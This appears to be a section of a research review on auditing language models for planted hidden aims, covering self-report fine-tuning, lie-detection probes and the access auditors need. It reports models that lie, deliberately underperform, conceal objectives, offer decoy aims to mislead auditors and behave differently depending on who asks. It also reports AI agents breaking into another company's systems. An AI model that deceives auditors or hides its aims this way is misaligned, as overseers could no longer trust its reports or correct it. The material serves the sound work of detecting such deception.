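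Conversation works best when the behaviour shows up in ordinary replies, as flattery and self-promotion do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical use. Auditors who could only talk to the models did better on those that put the bias into words more often (rank correlation 0.79). A narrow aim, however, may never come up in conversation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that conversation-only audits missed a planted loyalty until the auditor knew whom the model served, and that even models not trained to be loyal then sometimes gave replies that looked loyal.

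### Training a model to admit what it is doing

Developers could make the model more willing to confess instead of improving the auditor. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer school-level questions, sometimes wrongly, and then to say truthfully whether its answer was correct. The training set had 770 examples, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer for each of 385 questions. None of the examples involved a hidden aim.

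The model then carried out tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors. Its instructions also required it to use only American Airlines, although this cost far more, and to keep that secret. In control runs, it had only the ordinary task. After each task, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective. They then asked three open questions to find out what the objective was.

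GPT-4.1 without the extra training always denied having a hidden objective. After the training, it admitted to one nearly every time it had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of control runs. The F1 score was 0.98.

The model disclosed much less about what its hidden aim was than about whether it had one. Li and colleagues divided each aim into three details and counted a detail as disclosed only if it appeared in at least half of ten repetitions of the questions. The model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. On the worst task, an auditor would be almost certain that the model had a hidden aim but would learn, on average, less than one of the aim's three details.

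In another test, the model also had a decoy, an innocent second aim that it could confess to instead. On three of the four tasks, it still disclosed as much about its real aim as before, and it mentioned the decoy in only 10% to 32% of all trials. Decoys worked much better when the auditor began the confession and an unaltered model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed it. Claude disclosed every detail when it had no decoy, but when it had one, it named the decoy at least 97% of the time and disclosed 40% to 48% less about its real aim on three of the four tasks.

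Surprisingly, training a model to admit wrong answers in school subjects also made it more open about secret bookings. This happened only when the training also taught the model to make the mistakes itself. When the wrong answers were already in the text and the model learned only to admit them, it disclosed none of the details of its aims. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers used hard questions and trained the model to call its answers false although it apparently thought they were true.

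An important limit of the result is that the hidden aims were in the model's instructions, so the model could read them while answering and needed no knowledge of its own training. In one variant, the researchers left the working model unchanged and questioned a fine-tuned copy about transcripts of the original's work. The copy detected hidden aims almost as well, which suggests that the method mainly makes a model more likely to report what it can read. But the copy disclosed fewer details and no longer resisted decoys.

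The fine-tuned model also became less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. The developer's instructions included keeping the aim secret, so some of the confessions may reflect disobedience more than honesty. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience is the main cause, but their experiment does not separate it from honesty.

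Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found much weaker transfer in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. The models' AUC for spotting their own lies rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning.

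The two results are compatible. A model can easily report an aim written in its instructions, but it may have been unable to report some of the lies in the second study. For example, it might choose an answer because of a star next to it and then explain the choice by the question's content, without being able to detect the star's effect.

### Probes and questions on the same models

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It can be trained to estimate whether the model is lying, without needing a confession. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes on 13 Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They had trained these models in behaviours such as inventing citations, doing badly at mathematics in English, or acting on a secret belief about the user's gender. The models mentioned the behaviour in their private reasoning but denied it in their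 replies.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.50. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
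| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues devised the unrelated questions in 2023. The questions worked on instructed lies, even with recent models, but were useless on trained lies. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours that model, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies for which the lying model's private reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

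Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results from probes on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained the probes on about 163,000 transcripts. In most of these, the false statements contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the text. The researchers then asked each model whether it had a particular aim, using both an aim it had and one it did not. The model denied both, so its denial was a lie only when it had the aim.

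The researchers removed the private reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They compared the probe with the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. The table shows how many false denials each method caught when it flagged at most 2% of honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds help that could harm animals | 50% | 35% |
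| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is female | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is male | 25% | 61% |
| Recommends a fictional cloud provider | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 40% | 39% |

Neither method is clearly better. Both have a median AUC of about 0.91, but when set to raise few false alarms, they miss about 60% of a typical model's lies. The better method also depends on the aim, so an auditor could not know in advance which one to trust. The probes had a clearer advantage in a different task, detecting sabotage by agents as it happened.

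It is important to compare lies with honest answers from the same model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a text-based detector for models that deliberately underperform. It caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when all the texts came from one model, because it had learned to recognise the models.

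An auditor can use this kind of probe to check for an aim she already suspects, but not to discover one, because she has to name the aim in her question. If she asked once about each of 500 possible aims, and the model had one of them, a 2% false-alarm rate would lead her to flag about ten aims the model does not have. With the typical model, she would have a 40% chance of flagging the real one. She would then need other evidence to determine which of the flagged aims, if any, was real.

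The answer also depends on the situation in which the auditor asks. The model that recommends a fictional cloud provider does so only for business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free customers, so an auditor who posed as a free customer would have cleared it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the aim when it talks to free customers.

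Questioning works better after the behaviour has occurred. When the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming at mathematics, the probe's AUC for that model rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose for the other seven models, though only slightly for some.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from more access to a model, more examples and more computing power. One of their three tasks was to detect lies told by four language models. The models were instructed to lie, so the results do not directly apply to planted aims.

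An auditor who could see only the replies and the probabilities of their words reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts. Given the activations of the layer closest to the output, the auditor reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer reluctant to share its whole model could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing the activations of that one layer.

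This applies only to the kind of lie in the training data. On other kinds, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the transcripts. The probes did no better than guessing on one of these kinds, in which a model changed its answer because a user wanted to do harm. More examples of the original lies tended to make the results on new kinds slightly worse. AUC averages over all thresholds, so none of these figures is a false-alarm rate that an auditor could rely on.

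The access an auditor needs depends on what she is looking for. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries helped more than access to a classifier's internals when estimating whether it treats two groups differently, since the difference is already in its outputs. When the task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, the predictions alone were useless and the internal layers helped most. The study did not vary access to training data, which the teams in the 2025 game relied on most.

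Real auditors may get much less access than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

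### Whether planted aims resemble real ones

In these experiments, the researchers could check the auditor's conclusion against the aim they had planted, so their scores are valid even if a model's confession does not describe the computation behind its behaviour. In a real audit, nobody knows the aim in advance, so a confession is only a lead, which the auditor can follow up by giving the model tasks in which the aim should show or by searching the training data for the aim's source.

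Whether the success rates carry over depends on how closely planted aims resemble those that might arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted aims may be easier to find, because a short course of training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model. An aim that developed gradually might leave no such trace. But their models were also trained to withstand questioning, and a model with an accidental aim might not be.

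The way a hidden aim is planted makes a large difference to audit results. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% when the models had learned them from documents and had weaker concealment training, and 22.2% when they had learned them from conversations and had stronger concealment training. Nobody knows which setup is closer to an aim that arises by accident, so neither figure can be used to predict how a real audit would go.

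Cooney and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether models given a hidden aim are lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. The researchers examined seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases outside its training. If a model doesn't hold the belief it is supposed to conceal, a lie detector that classifies it as honest may be correct.

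The researchers tried to avoid this problem by testing their models on tasks that required the planted belief without asking about it. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. Their newer models used the planted gender in 78% of such cases. But these models had learned by imitating a model that followed written instructions, so their lies may still be more like lies told on instruction than lies that develop in training.

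Hollinsworth and colleagues studied one case that no researcher had planted, the false statements that models developed in China often make about politically sensitive subjects. On the four larger Qwen models they tested, their two best probes flagged 86% to 100% of the false answers and at most 4% of the true ones. They left out answers that were not clearly true or false, which made the task easier. These lies also concern facts that the model can state correctly at other times.

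Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that pursues a harmful aim without being aware enough of the aim to report it, even if the model answered every question honestly. Neither questioning nor a lie detector would expose such an aim, so an auditor would have to find it in what the model does.
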